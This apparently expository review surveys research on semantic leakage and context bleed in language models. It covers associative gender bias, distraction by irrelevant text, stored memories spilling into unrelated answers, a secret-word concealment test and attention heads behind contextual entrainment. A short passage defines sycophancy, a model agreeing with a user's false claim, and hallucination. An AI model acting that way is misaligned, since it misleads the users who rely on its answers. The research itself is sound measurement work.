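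Mentioning that someone walked past a store associated with women was enough to change the models' answers. Across all female-associated concepts and all nine models, the share of female answers in the indirect condition rose from 14.2% with the control to 34.8% with the concept. Averaged over male and female concepts, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as in the direct condition. Chen and colleagues call this associative gender bias, meaning that a stereotyped concept affects the answer merely by being present in the scene.

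They also measured the effect on next-token probabilities in four base models. They added up the probabilities of tokens such as "She" and of tokens such as "He" immediately after the sentence about the store, and calculated

shift = ln(P(female) / P(male)) with the concept − ln(P(female) / P(male)) with the control

The sign is reversed for male-associated concepts, so a positive number always means a shift towards the stereotype. The average was 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one, which means that shopping at the store multiplied the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by about 2.2, and walking past it multiplied them by about 1.9.

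The controls were again imperfect, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Gender-neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also moved the models slightly towards female pronouns, by 0.11 to 0.23 in the indirect condition. This offset cancels out in the averages of 0.81 and 0.66 because it raises the shift for female concepts and lowers it for male ones. It still inflates the average indirect shift for female concepts alone, which was 0.91. The rise from 14.2% to 34.8% also covers only female concepts, so the offset may account for part of it.

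The indirect condition is the better evidence of undue influence. Chen and colleagues treat shopping at a cosmetics store as uninformative about gender, but women probably make up most of the customers, in which case a moderate shift would be correct. In the indirect condition, the person only walks past the store, which almost anyone might do. Some of their other indirect prompts reveal more about gender. In one, the person saw an online advertisement for the store, and advertisers often choose their audience by gender. In another, the person mentioned a friend who works, for example, as a nurse, and people's friends are often of their own gender.

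### Three senses of "irrelevant"

Much of the disagreement arises because "irrelevant" can mean three different things.

An attribute is **uninformative in fact** when it doesn't change the probability of the right answer, or changes it only negligibly. For example, the colour of an envelope doesn't depend on whether someone used the idiom "green light". Frequency data can settle such cases where it is available.

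An influence can be undue even when the attribute helps predict the outcome, because a law or a moral rule may forbid using it. In the United States, for example, a lender may not refuse a loan because of the applicant's race, whatever the statistics on repayment by race show.

An influence can be informative and still be undue if it falls outside the task. A pupil's earlier marks help predict the quality of the next essay, and no general rule forbids a teacher from looking at them. But if the task is to mark that essay, the earlier marks should not affect the result.

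People often disapprove of others for using an informative attribute as evidence, but use it themselves. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, reanalysed an experiment in which 348 people used gender as evidence when estimating whether a man or a woman was the pilot of a plane. The same people then rated a statement by "Person X", who had heard that a man and a woman both performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. Their median ratings of the statement's fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence were 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, indicating mild disapproval. GPT-4o gave a median of 2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 1.

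Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy in the models as well as in people, but the evidence about the models is weaker. In a related task, both models almost always estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. On that assumption, anyone who performed surgery is a doctor, and Person X is mistaken. The human participants in that task tended to think that some nurses perform surgery, so gender could still be informative for them.

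An attribute can be irrelevant in one sense and relevant in another, as with a postcode in a loan file. The postcode may well predict repayment, because unemployment and house prices vary by area. Where neighbourhoods are racially divided, it also carries information about race, so a lender who relies on it may be using race indirectly. And if the bank holds the postcode only to send letters, using it in the decision is outside the task. A complaint that the postcode "leaked" into a refusal is therefore incomplete without a reason why its influence was wrong.

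In a case of chest pain, by contrast, the patient's sex is relevant in all three respects, because the probability of heart disease differs between men and women of the same age, doctors are allowed to use this difference, and the task is diagnosis. A model that gives men and women exactly the same assessment could therefore be wrong. But the influence can be undue if it is too large, or if it comes from a stereotype that women exaggerate pain. Before swapping the patient's sex, a tester has to decide what change in the assessment, if any, would be medically justified.

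A doctor's occupation may say a little about their favourite song, since instructors use the beat of "Stayin' Alive" to teach the rhythm of chest compressions. But even if doctors named it twice as often as other people do, it would be the favourite of very few of them. The task is to guess a song, and nobody forbids using the occupation to do it, so the influence is undue only if it is too large. If the model answers "Stayin' Alive" to most prompts about doctors, the influence is undue but harmless.

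### How leakage differs from related faults

Leakage is most easily confused with distraction, in which irrelevant text makes a model get a problem wrong. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems sharply reduced the accuracy of the models of the time. Newer models still have this weakness. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.7% on the plain problems, 83.3% with an unrelated chat added and 81.3% with an unrelated document added. The 2025 contest has only 30 problems, so the larger drop is about two problems, but all seven models did worse with the unrelated documents, by 6 to 23 percentage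 points.

In a larger experiment, *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) added a passage, typically about 37 words long, to each of 60 graduate microeconomics problems. The passages looked relevant but did not change the answers. Across 38 models, they lowered the probability of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the models did worse. Reasoning models lost about as much as the others. Asking for a full explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the loss caused by the added passages. Akimitsu used another language model to mark the answers, and a second one agreed with 97.6% of the marks it checked.

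The content of the irrelevant text also matters. In the maths word problems of *DAGGER* (2026), the most harmful additions were quantities belonging to a related person or thing, which the models confused with the quantities they needed. One small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% accuracy.

If text added to a problem with a numerical answer leads a model to the wrong number, the fault is the error itself, and the number needn't have anything to do with the text's meaning. Semantic leakage often occurs in tasks with no right answer, where the sign of it is an output that resembles a concept in the prompt. Both can occur together, for example if the name Joy lowers a patient's triage level and the level is wrong.

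A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that doesn't hold elsewhere. An image classifier trained mostly on photographs of cows in fields may fail to recognise a cow on a beach because it has learned to rely on the grass. Such correlations are a likely source of leakage, but they don't have to involve the meaning of words. For example, a text classifier might learn to rely on the length of a review.

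Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a user writes that Sydney is surely the capital of Australia and the model agrees, it is following the user's opinion. In the yellow example, the user expresses no opinion about the man's job and has nothing to gain from the answer "school bus driver".

Hallucination means a model presents something false or invented as fact, such as a court ruling that doesn't exist. A leak needn't involve a falsehood. If a prompt says a fictional man likes yellow and the model makes him a school bus driver, it hasn't said anything false. An invented ruling also isn't a leak unless it resembles some irrelevant word in the prompt. Marcus thinks many hallucinations come from the same overgeneralisation as leakage, which may be right, but he doesn't estimate how many.

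Finally, a model's answers can change with the format of a prompt even if its meaning stays the same. In a pilot study by Vitali and Banaji, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated Person X differently depending on whether the prompt mentioned the man or the woman first, although neither order added a concept that could leak. Format also affects leakage tests, because adding a sentence about koalas changes the prompt's length and structure as well as its content. But these format changes should not shift the output towards koalas in particular, so on average they would not raise the Leak-Rate.

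## Leakage from context that should stay unused

In the yellow and koala examples, the irrelevant words are part of the request. Commercial products usually add other material to the context, such as a system prompt or notes about the user, and for many requests, none of it is relevant. Context bleed occurs when material added for one purpose affects an output it is irrelevant to.

Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, describes a harmless case. He gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The new image also contained a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. The name very likely came from his earlier chats, because ChatGPT adds a summary of them to each new conversation and his included the town. The feature also spoiled an experiment in which he asked ChatGPT to work out where a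 photo of his neighbourhood was taken. He had to start again when he realised that it could have got the town from past chats.

A system prompt can also leak into unrelated replies. Holtzman and West imagine a financial assistant whose system prompt forbids it to mention that the company is low on capital. When a user requests a report on something else, the assistant writes phrases such as "running out of money", and an attentive reader may guess that the company is short of capital. Earlier topics and retrieved documents can leak in the same way. A user who has been planning a funeral might ask for a birthday greeting and get a sombre one. If a search for information on parental leave also retrieves a memo on redundancies, the reply might sound like a warning.

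The sombre greeting would be both semantic leakage and context bleed, because the meaning of the earlier messages affects the new text. The Half Moon Bay sign is a simpler kind of context bleed, because it repeats a stored fact word for word.

### A secret word in a story

Holtzman and West tested whether models can keep a word in the context from affecting what they write. They gave each of seven models a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. The 15 words included objects such as "violin", abstract ideas such as "patience" and fairly neutral words such as "invoice". No story contained its secret word, but when the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a woman who finds a slender stringed instrument and draws a bow across it.

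A forced-choice test measures the leakage. A guesser, usually the same model that wrote the stories, sees two stories written with different secret words and must say which one was written with a given word, such as "violin". It can't answer "neither". If the stories contain no information about the word, the guesser will be right 50% of the time by chance.

Guessers often favour one position. When Holtzman and West showed each pair in only one order, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the first story 76% of the time. They therefore counterbalanced the order by showing every pair both ways round, so a guesser that always picks the first story scores exactly 50%. They also asked about both secret words in each pair. Fifteen stories make 105 pairs, so two orders and two questions give 420 trials per model.

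The table shows the percentage of trials in which the guesser chose correctly. The last column shows results under a stricter instruction to avoid every theme and image associated with the word. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have slightly fewer trials because some calls failed.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid its themes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 |
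| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 |

The clues are in the text, and a model can find them without recognising its own habits. When Claude Opus 4.6 read DeepSeek's stories, it chose correctly 86.7% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did.

Holtzman and West's significance tests treat the 420 trials as independent, but each model wrote only 15 stories and each story appears in 56 trials. The scores are therefore less certain than they would be with 420 independent trials. The main result still looks solid, because the top four models also scored between 60% and 78% on two other sets of 15 words, one drawn at random from a list of common nouns and one that each model chose.

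The instruction not to reveal the word reduced leakage in most models. When the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, Llama 4, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 all scored between 97% and 100%. Asking for secrecy lowered GPT-5.4's score by 57 points and the other three models' scores by 20 to 27 points. Opus scored 78% with or without the instruction.

The word's position also mattered. Moving it from the system prompt to the user's message raised the scores of all five models that Holtzman and West tested this way. DeepSeek rose to 93.6%, Llama 4 to 88.6% and Sonnet to 86.9%, while Opus barely changed (79.5%). GPT-5.4 went from 41.9% to 55.5%, which is a change of direction more than an increase, since the scores are on opposite sides of chance and within about 8 points of it.

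### Why a score below chance is also a signal

A score below 50% also indicates leakage, though it might look like very good secrecy. If the stories contained no information about the word, the guesser would be right about half the time however it chose. With the stricter instruction, GPT-5.4 picked the wrong story in 91% of trials, so anyone who knows this can reverse its answers and be right 91% of the time. The amount of leakage therefore depends on the distance from 50% in either direction.

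GPT-5.4's 41.9% under the ordinary instruction is a less certain case. The guesser was right in every trial that asked about "entropy" and wrong in every trial that asked about "bracket". With results this uneven, an average over 15 words could easily differ from 50% by 8 points by chance. GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% on the other two sets of words (41.0% and 32.6%), so the tendency may be real. However, DeepSeek scored exactly 50% when it read GPT-5.4's stories.

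The stricter instruction pushed every model except DeepSeek far below 50%. When Opus had to avoid "patience", it wrote about a man who throws a plate at the kitchen wall and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. The guesser chooses the story that seems closer to patience, which is the other one.

Even a model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would let the word affect what the story is about. If the word had no influence, the story would resemble one written without the word in the prompt, and might well include someone waiting for a bus. A model that obeys the instruction leaves out the wait and picks a subject far from patience. Holtzman and West also suspect that a model has to process a word to avoid it, which would let the word influence the text, but their experiment did not look inside the models.

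When told to avoid the themes of a secret word, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the word was. But it set the story for the word "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room, so a reader who knew Sonnet's habit could have guessed the word from the missing lighthouse.

The stricter instruction does help with the narrower goal of hiding the exact word. In another test, guessers had up to 20 attempts to name it, and they succeeded in 45 of 210 trials with the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 with the stricter one. This is useful to an operator who wants to keep a secret from readers, but not to a hospital that needs a triage note to be unaffected by the name Joy.

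Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a second word instead of the secret one. With Llama 4, the score for the secret word fell to 51%, but the guesser identified the decoy's story 71% of the time. The shift was partial for DeepSeek and Opus, whose scores for the secret word fell by 16 to 19 points, and Sonnet showed no shift. A decoy can therefore protect a secret word, but only because another irrelevant word influences the story instead.

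In 75 decoy trials, guessers named the secret word in 12 and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same trial. Holtzman and West see this as a sign that a story leans towards one concept at a time. The evidence is weak, because with so few correct guesses, we would expect guessers to name both words in only one or two trials even if the two outcomes were unrelated.

The secret-word test is more extreme than ordinary use because the prompt contains little except the word and the request, and calling the word a secret makes it prominent. Leakage might be weaker if the word were one detail among many. But leakage also occurs beyond single words in stories. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that models' ordinary outputs can carry information about private material in the context even when the models refuse to reveal it.

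### Stored memories in unrelated answers

Assistants with memory are a more realistic test, because they routinely carry facts about the user into conversations where those facts aren't needed. Researchers call the excessive or inappropriate use of such facts over-personalization. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes it as a central challenge now that leading developers are releasing personalized agents.

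In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories about one part of a user's life affect answers about another. They wrote 200 cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories in the system prompt, including some from other areas that the question didn't need. Eighteen models answered each question three times. Another model graded the influence of the memories from 1 to 5, and a case counted as a failure if any of the three answers scored 3 or more. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

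These figures are a poor guide to how often memories wrongly affect answers in everyday chats, because Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic search to find combinations of memories and questions that provoked failures. Counting a case as failed if any of three answers is bad also raises the rate. If a model fails 53% of cases, the share of its answers that fail could be about 22% if every answer has the same independent chance of failing (1 − 0.78³ ≈ 0.53), or much closer to 53% if the same cases fail every time.

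As a control, Pulipaka and colleagues shuffled the memories at random among the cases, and failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. So the failures came largely from memories with some link to the question, not from the presence of a memory list. Some failures resembled the case of Henry's koalas, because the model applied the user's own traits to another person in the question. Such cases had an average failure rate of 45%.

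The software that selects memories can add to the problem. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes 318 questions on topics outside the users' stored interests. A model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it avoided needless personal references. GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 without memory, because it had nothing personal to mention. It scored 77.6 with a simple search over past conversations and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system that organises memories into a profile of the user. The memory systems tested often returned entries even when none were related to the question, so the language model had to ignore them.

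Models are poor at recognizing when to ignore a stored preference, even when the prompt tells them to consider whether a memory applies. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes strongly rhythmic music and asks for audio to fall asleep to. In its test, the model sees a request and one stored preference, and must say whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose correctly 86% of the time, while four models scored between 6% and 38%, with GPT-5 at 12%.

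A stricter filter reduces the use of irrelevant memories but also removes useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories whose cosine similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut the average failure rate from 50% to 0% on their 200 cases, which needed no memory, but raised failures from 20% to 97% on questions that needed one. Using a second language model to choose the memories gave a milder trade-off. Failures fell from 50% to 31% when no memory was needed and rose from 19% to 27% when one was.

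Users disagree about the value of memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with the person's memories and one without.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | About the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
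| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The first two rows show no clear preference, and only pushing the model to use memories whenever possible produced a sizeable gap. The judgements were also fairly unstable. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The researchers selected questions for which memory made a substantial difference, so the percentages don't describe a typical conversation.

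### Testing in the format the system will use

A model that appears unaffected by irrelevant material in one kind of output can leak it clearly in another. Holtzman and West repeated their secret-word test on other kinds of text, with the ordinary instruction. The figures are again the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Stories | Long jokes | Essays | Short jokes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
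| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 56.7 | 71.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 70.0 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 49.5 | 50.0 |

The short jokes averaged about 12 words, and the guesser's accuracy on them was close to chance for every model. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the guesser could not tell those words apart. Someone who tested only short jokes would conclude that these models ignore the secret word.

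Length is only part of the explanation, and it probably matters less than the number of choices left open to the model. The essays averaged about 380 words, not much less than the stories' 450, yet only Llama 4 clearly leaked in them. Holtzman and West think the essays' fixed five-paragraph structure leaves less room for the word to influence the text.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compared two output formats on the same material. Each of its 1,227 pairs has one stored preference, one request and two situations, and the preference should guide the answer only in the first situation. In one example, the stored preference is for single-origin coffee poured by hand, and the user asks what to buy at a market stall. The user's wristband has plenty of credit in the first situation but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second.

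Eight models chose from four prepared replies and then, in a separate test, wrote their own. In multiple choice, seven of them handled both situations correctly in 54% to 66% of pairs, and Grok 4.6 did so in 24%. When they wrote their own replies, all eight used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. This error was about as common on pairs that the same model had answered correctly in multiple choice. For example, Claude Opus 5 chose the cheap house coffee from the list when credit was short, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

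The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. With a list of replies, the model can see that setting the preference aside is an option. For the written answers, Lu and colleagues excluded those that hedged between two options and had another model judge whether an answer used the preference, even implicitly. But the stored preference clearly has a large effect on the written answers. In situations where it should not apply, GPT-6 Astra's average score for using it was 67 out of 100 with the memories in the context and 11 without them.

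Stricter prompts also looked more effective in multiple choice. One prompt told models to distinguish whether a preference is true from whether it applies, and it reduced Opus 5's wrong use of preferences from 11.5% to 3.6%. In written answers, GPT-6 Astra still used the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs under stricter prompting, down from 71%. A developer who tested the new prompt only with multiple-choice questions would overestimate how much it helped.

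A test of context bleed should use the deployed system's output format. If a hospital's model writes full triage notes, asking it only for an urgency level could miss a change in how the note describes the patient. Conversely, leakage in a story doesn't show that an urgency level would change. When the system produces both a level and a note, the tester has to check both.

The irrelevant material should also be where the deployed system puts it, since moving the secret word into the user's message changed the scores. For stored memories, *HUSH-Bench* (2026) uses a suitable control, comparing the same harmless prompt with and without a sensitive history. The tester's own account should also have no memory of old chats, which may otherwise affect the results, as they did in Willison's photo experiment.

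Grading long answers is also difficult because there are usually too many for people to read. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic judges were substantially more likely than users to choose the answers that used memories. A judge asked only for the better answer may therefore reward context bleed. It is safer to ask the judge whether the answer uses a particular stored fact that the request didn't need, and to have people check a sample of the verdicts.

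## Why irrelevant words change the output

A model may repeat an irrelevant word, as with the "tangerine orange" candles, or write something associated with it, as with the stringed instrument in the story for the secret word "violin". Repetition and association may have different causes, and experiments have so far explained repetition better.

### Contextual entrainment

Contextual entrainment is the rise in a token's probability merely because the token appeared earlier in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found it in all five models they tested, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They took questions with known answers and put one of four kinds of context in front. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside?", the contexts were:

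| Kind of context | Text before the question | Token they tracked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

Niu and colleagues compared the token's logit with and without the context. On average, every kind of context raised it, even a single random word. The tokens typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could multiply it by 10 to 100. A token that starts at 1 in 100,000 is still unlikely after a hundredfold rise, so entrainment often doesn't change the output.

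A random word has no bearing on mangoes, so the effect can occur without any link in meaning. But meaning affects its size. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so "green" in the example would gain more than "white". The experiment doesn't show why false statements did more.

Context that lacks the answer can still help a model produce it. When Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top choices included "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came first, the model favoured "Spanish". A developer who removed every influence of such context would also lose this benefit.

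### The attention heads behind entrainment

Each layer of the models in these experiments contains attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is computing the next one. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. To find the heads responsible for entrainment, Niu and colleagues gave each head an on/off switch and trained the switches while leaving the model unchanged. The training rewarded settings that increased the correct token's lead over the token from the context, and it penalised switching off many heads. They ran a separate search for each relation (a type of fact, such as a country's capital).

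The search picked 36 heads for countries and capitals, or 3.5% of the total. The table shows averages for facts that Niu and colleagues left out of the search.

| Condition | Lead of the correct token (logits) | Rank of the token from the context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No context | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| Context, all heads on | 7.69 | 38 |
| Context, 36 heads off | 13.20 | 1,290 |

The context moved the wrong capital from about 1,757th place to 38th, and switching off the heads largely reversed this. The correct capital stayed in first place throughout, so the context made the wrong answer more likely without making it the model's top choice. With the heads off, the correct capital's lead over the wrong one was larger than it had been without any context. The search had selected for a wide lead, not a return to normal behaviour, so the heads may do more than cause entrainment. Still, switching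 them off lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points on tests of arithmetic, spelling correction and translation.

The searches picked between 30 and 110 heads for each of 15 relations. The sets differed, with some overlap, and Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation. If they are right, a developer can't protect a general-purpose system by switching off one small set of heads.

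Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, did find a shared set. They studied whole sentences in 26 models. For example, they put "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in, and measured how much more likely the model became to answer with the sentence about Paris. Their score is the average change in the natural logarithm of each token's probability:

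score = average over the sentence's tokens of [ln p(with context) − ln p(without context)]

A score of 2 means that each token became about seven times as likely, on geometric average. The context also changed the answers the models wrote. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 79.4% of questions correctly without context and 44.7% after a true statement about something else. It answered only 22.4% correctly after a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", but this is weaker evidence about irrelevant text because the statement is relevant to the question.

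Liu and Chu ran head searches for 16 relations in each of six models. They called a head shared if at least 8 of the 16 searches picked it. Shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads.

| Heads switched off | Average entrainment score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.02 |
| Random heads, as many as in the shared set | 2.01 |
| Shared heads | 1.11 |
| Heads found for the relation being tested | 0.05 |

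Switching off the shared heads roughly halved the score. It lowered accuracy without context by an average of 2.3 points and raised accuracy with context by 3.8.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested the claim of specific heads more directly. They used 19 relations, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept only cases in which the first sentence clearly reduced the lead of the correct answer, about three-quarters of the total, and measured how much of the lost lead came back:

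recovery = (lead with context and heads off − lead with context) / (lead without context − lead with context)

A recovery of 1 means that switching off the heads exactly undid the effect of the context. A common set of 80 heads, found by searching over all the relations together, gave an average recovery of 1.46, while sets of 80 heads found by searching on the tested relation alone gave 1.40. On average, the common set shared about 33 heads with a single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The relation still mattered, because a set found on one relation beat the average set by 0.51 on that relation but by only 0.07 on other relations of the same broad type.

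The evidence therefore favours a mixture of shared and specific heads. The two later studies' results seem to conflict, since switching off the shared heads halved entrainment in one and more than undid it in the other. Much of this difference is probably due to how many heads were switched off. In Llama 3.1 8B, 2% to 4% of the heads is about 20 to 40, and when Zheng and Shi switched off that many of their common heads, recovery was 0.21 with 20 heads and 0.72 with 40.

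### From "yellow" to "school bus driver"

Entrainment raises the probability of words already in the prompt, such as "yellow", but in the standard example of leakage the model wrote "school bus driver", which shares no word with the prompt. The head experiments measured words and sentences from the prompt, so they don't show whether switching off these heads would also stop a model from writing that a man who likes koalas eats eucalyptus.

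Entrainment, the tendency to repeat words from the prompt, may be enough to explain some examples of leakage. One prompt said a woman "gave him the green light" and ended by asking for the colour of an envelope, so the model could repeat "green". The completion in which a father worked "as a tiger in a zoo" also repeats a word from its prompt. But the eucalyptus and the ankle injury after "cold feet" require an association, because neither was mentioned in its prompt.

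Early work on distraction has the same ambiguity. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, put a misleading word, or "misprime", before a fill-in-the-blank question, as in "Talk? Birds can". They found that misprimes easily distracted the models of the time. If a model answers that birds can talk, entrainment is enough to explain the answer, because "talk" was already in the prompt.

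For "yellow" to affect what follows "He works as a" by association, the model must link the word to yellow things and get from those to a job that fits the sentence. It could learn such links from next-token prediction, since texts that mention koalas often mention eucalyptus too. The links need not track who likes what, which fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that telling a model Henry likes koalas affects what it gives as Michael's favourite food.

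Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, studied errors that combine these steps. When they asked a model for the original language of a work called *A Secret*, it answered "French". When they put "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" before the question, it answered "Japanese", a word it could not have copied from the prompt. They propose that the question determines a class of answer (a language), the context supplies a feature (Honda is from Japan), and the model combines the two. If leakage works the same way, combining "occupation" with "yellow" would give a school bus driver, and combining "food" with "koalas" would give eucalyptus leaves. This extension is plausible, but their experiments did not test it, since they used factual questions and base models.

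Researchers paired about 27,600 questions with 3,900 unrelated statements each. Adding a statement changed 38% of Llama 3 8B's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%. Accuracy understates the influence of the added statements because it stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another.

To test their explanation, Cheng and colleagues examined 500 candidate answers that were among a model's top three with the context but outside its top ten without it. In 71% of them, they could identify a feature from the context and the answer belonged to the right class. The explanation doesn't cover the other 29%. The sample included only candidates that the context had strongly promoted, and some of these were not the model's final answer, so the 71% doesn't estimate how often context changes an answer.

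Measurements inside Llama 3 8B fit the proposal. General words such as "languages" were prominent in the lower layers, and particular languages became stronger from about the middle layers. Information from the question then competed with information from the context, mostly between layers 17 and 24. Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 cases in which the context had determined the answer and blocked the flow of information from the context at those two layers. The answer changed to one based on the question in 465 cases. The average probability of the context-based answer fell by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 when they blocked it at two random layers. They did not trace the competition to individual heads, so it is unclear whether the entrainment heads take part.

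Gonen and colleagues connect leakage with knowledge overshadowing, an error that Zhang and colleagues described in 2024. In overshadowing, a strong association with one part of a question overrides a more relevant part, and the model gives a wrong answer. For example, a model asked for a vegetarian speciality from a town famous for its sausages might recommend a sausage. The town is relevant, but its association with sausages has overridden "vegetarian". Overshadowing adds little to the explanation of the yellow example, because the prompt contains no information about the man's job for the colour to override. It could matter more in a triage note, if associations with the name Joy overrode the chest pain.

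### Instruction tuning

Gonen and colleagues suggested that instruction-tuned models have higher Leak-Rates because tuning may reward answers that seem informative. For example, "school bus driver" seems more informative about the man than "teacher". They left this hypothesis for later work.

Later experiments by Köprü and colleagues bear only indirectly on the idea that a general reward for specific answers explains tuning's effect on leakage. They found that tuning had as mixed an effect on sentiment leakage as on semantic leakage. On the automatic samples, five of six tuned models leaked more sentiment than their base versions, but on the hand-made samples two leaked more, three leaked less and one was the same. A general reward for specific answers doesn't easily explain an effect whose direction depends on the prompts.

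Liu and Chu found that tuning makes models better at answering correctly despite misleading context. Averaged across three kinds of context, the loss of accuracy fell from 25.5 points in the base model to 15.3 in the tuned one for Gemma 2 9B, from 31.9 to 9.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 13.5 to 4.5 for Mistral 7B. Entrainment hardly changed, with scores of 2.11 in the base Llama and 2.14 in the tuned one. These results don't contradict the hypothesis. The questions have right answers, and tuning presumably doesn't reward a wrong country for being specific, whereas a prompt like "He works as a" has no right answer to limit the effect of an association.

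Tuning might also raise Leak-Rates by concentrating probability on fewer answers, much as a lower temperature does. The Llama models leaked most at temperature 0, so this could account for part of the gap. If it does, the gap should shrink when both versions run at temperature 0, because both then always pick their top token. Researchers could test the original hypothesis directly by tuning two copies of one base model on the same requests, rewarding specific answers in only one, and comparing their Leak-Rates.

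### Model size

Studies disagree about whether larger models leak more. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measure entrainment in two older model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. The table lists their main results beside the leakage results, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Study | What it measured | Models | Change with size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
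| *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* | Leak-Rate | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | Tends to rise, with exceptions |
| Holtzman and West | Secret-word test | Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | Rises from 59% to 83–84% |
| Köprü and colleagues | Leak-Rate, hand-made samples | Llama base models, 1B to 8B | Falls from 83% to 69% |
| Köprü and colleagues | Sentiment leakage, automatic samples | Tuned Llama models, 1B to 8B | Falls from 80% to 66% |
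| Cheng and colleagues | Top answer comes from the context | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | About the same (25% and 24%) |
| Kukreja and colleagues | Logit rise of a random token | Cerebras-GPT, 0.1B to 13B | Rises from 0.82 to 1.97 |
| Kukreja and colleagues | Logit rise of a token from a false statement | Cerebras-GPT, 0.1B to 13B | Falls from 9.69 to 2.30 |
| Liu and Chu | Entrainment score of an opinion in the prompt | Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | Falls from 3.91 to 3.35 |

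Like Smilga, Köprü and colleagues tested the tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and computed similarity with SentenceBERT, but the two studies' results conflict. As model size increased, the Leak-Rate rose from 61% to 70% to 80% on Smilga's colour prompts but fell from 91% to 87% to 79% on the automatic samples of Köprü and colleagues. Because both studies used these models, the prompts and the settings for generating text are more likely to explain the difference. Köprü and colleagues used a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. This would discourage the repetition behind the 3B model's high score on the colour prompts.

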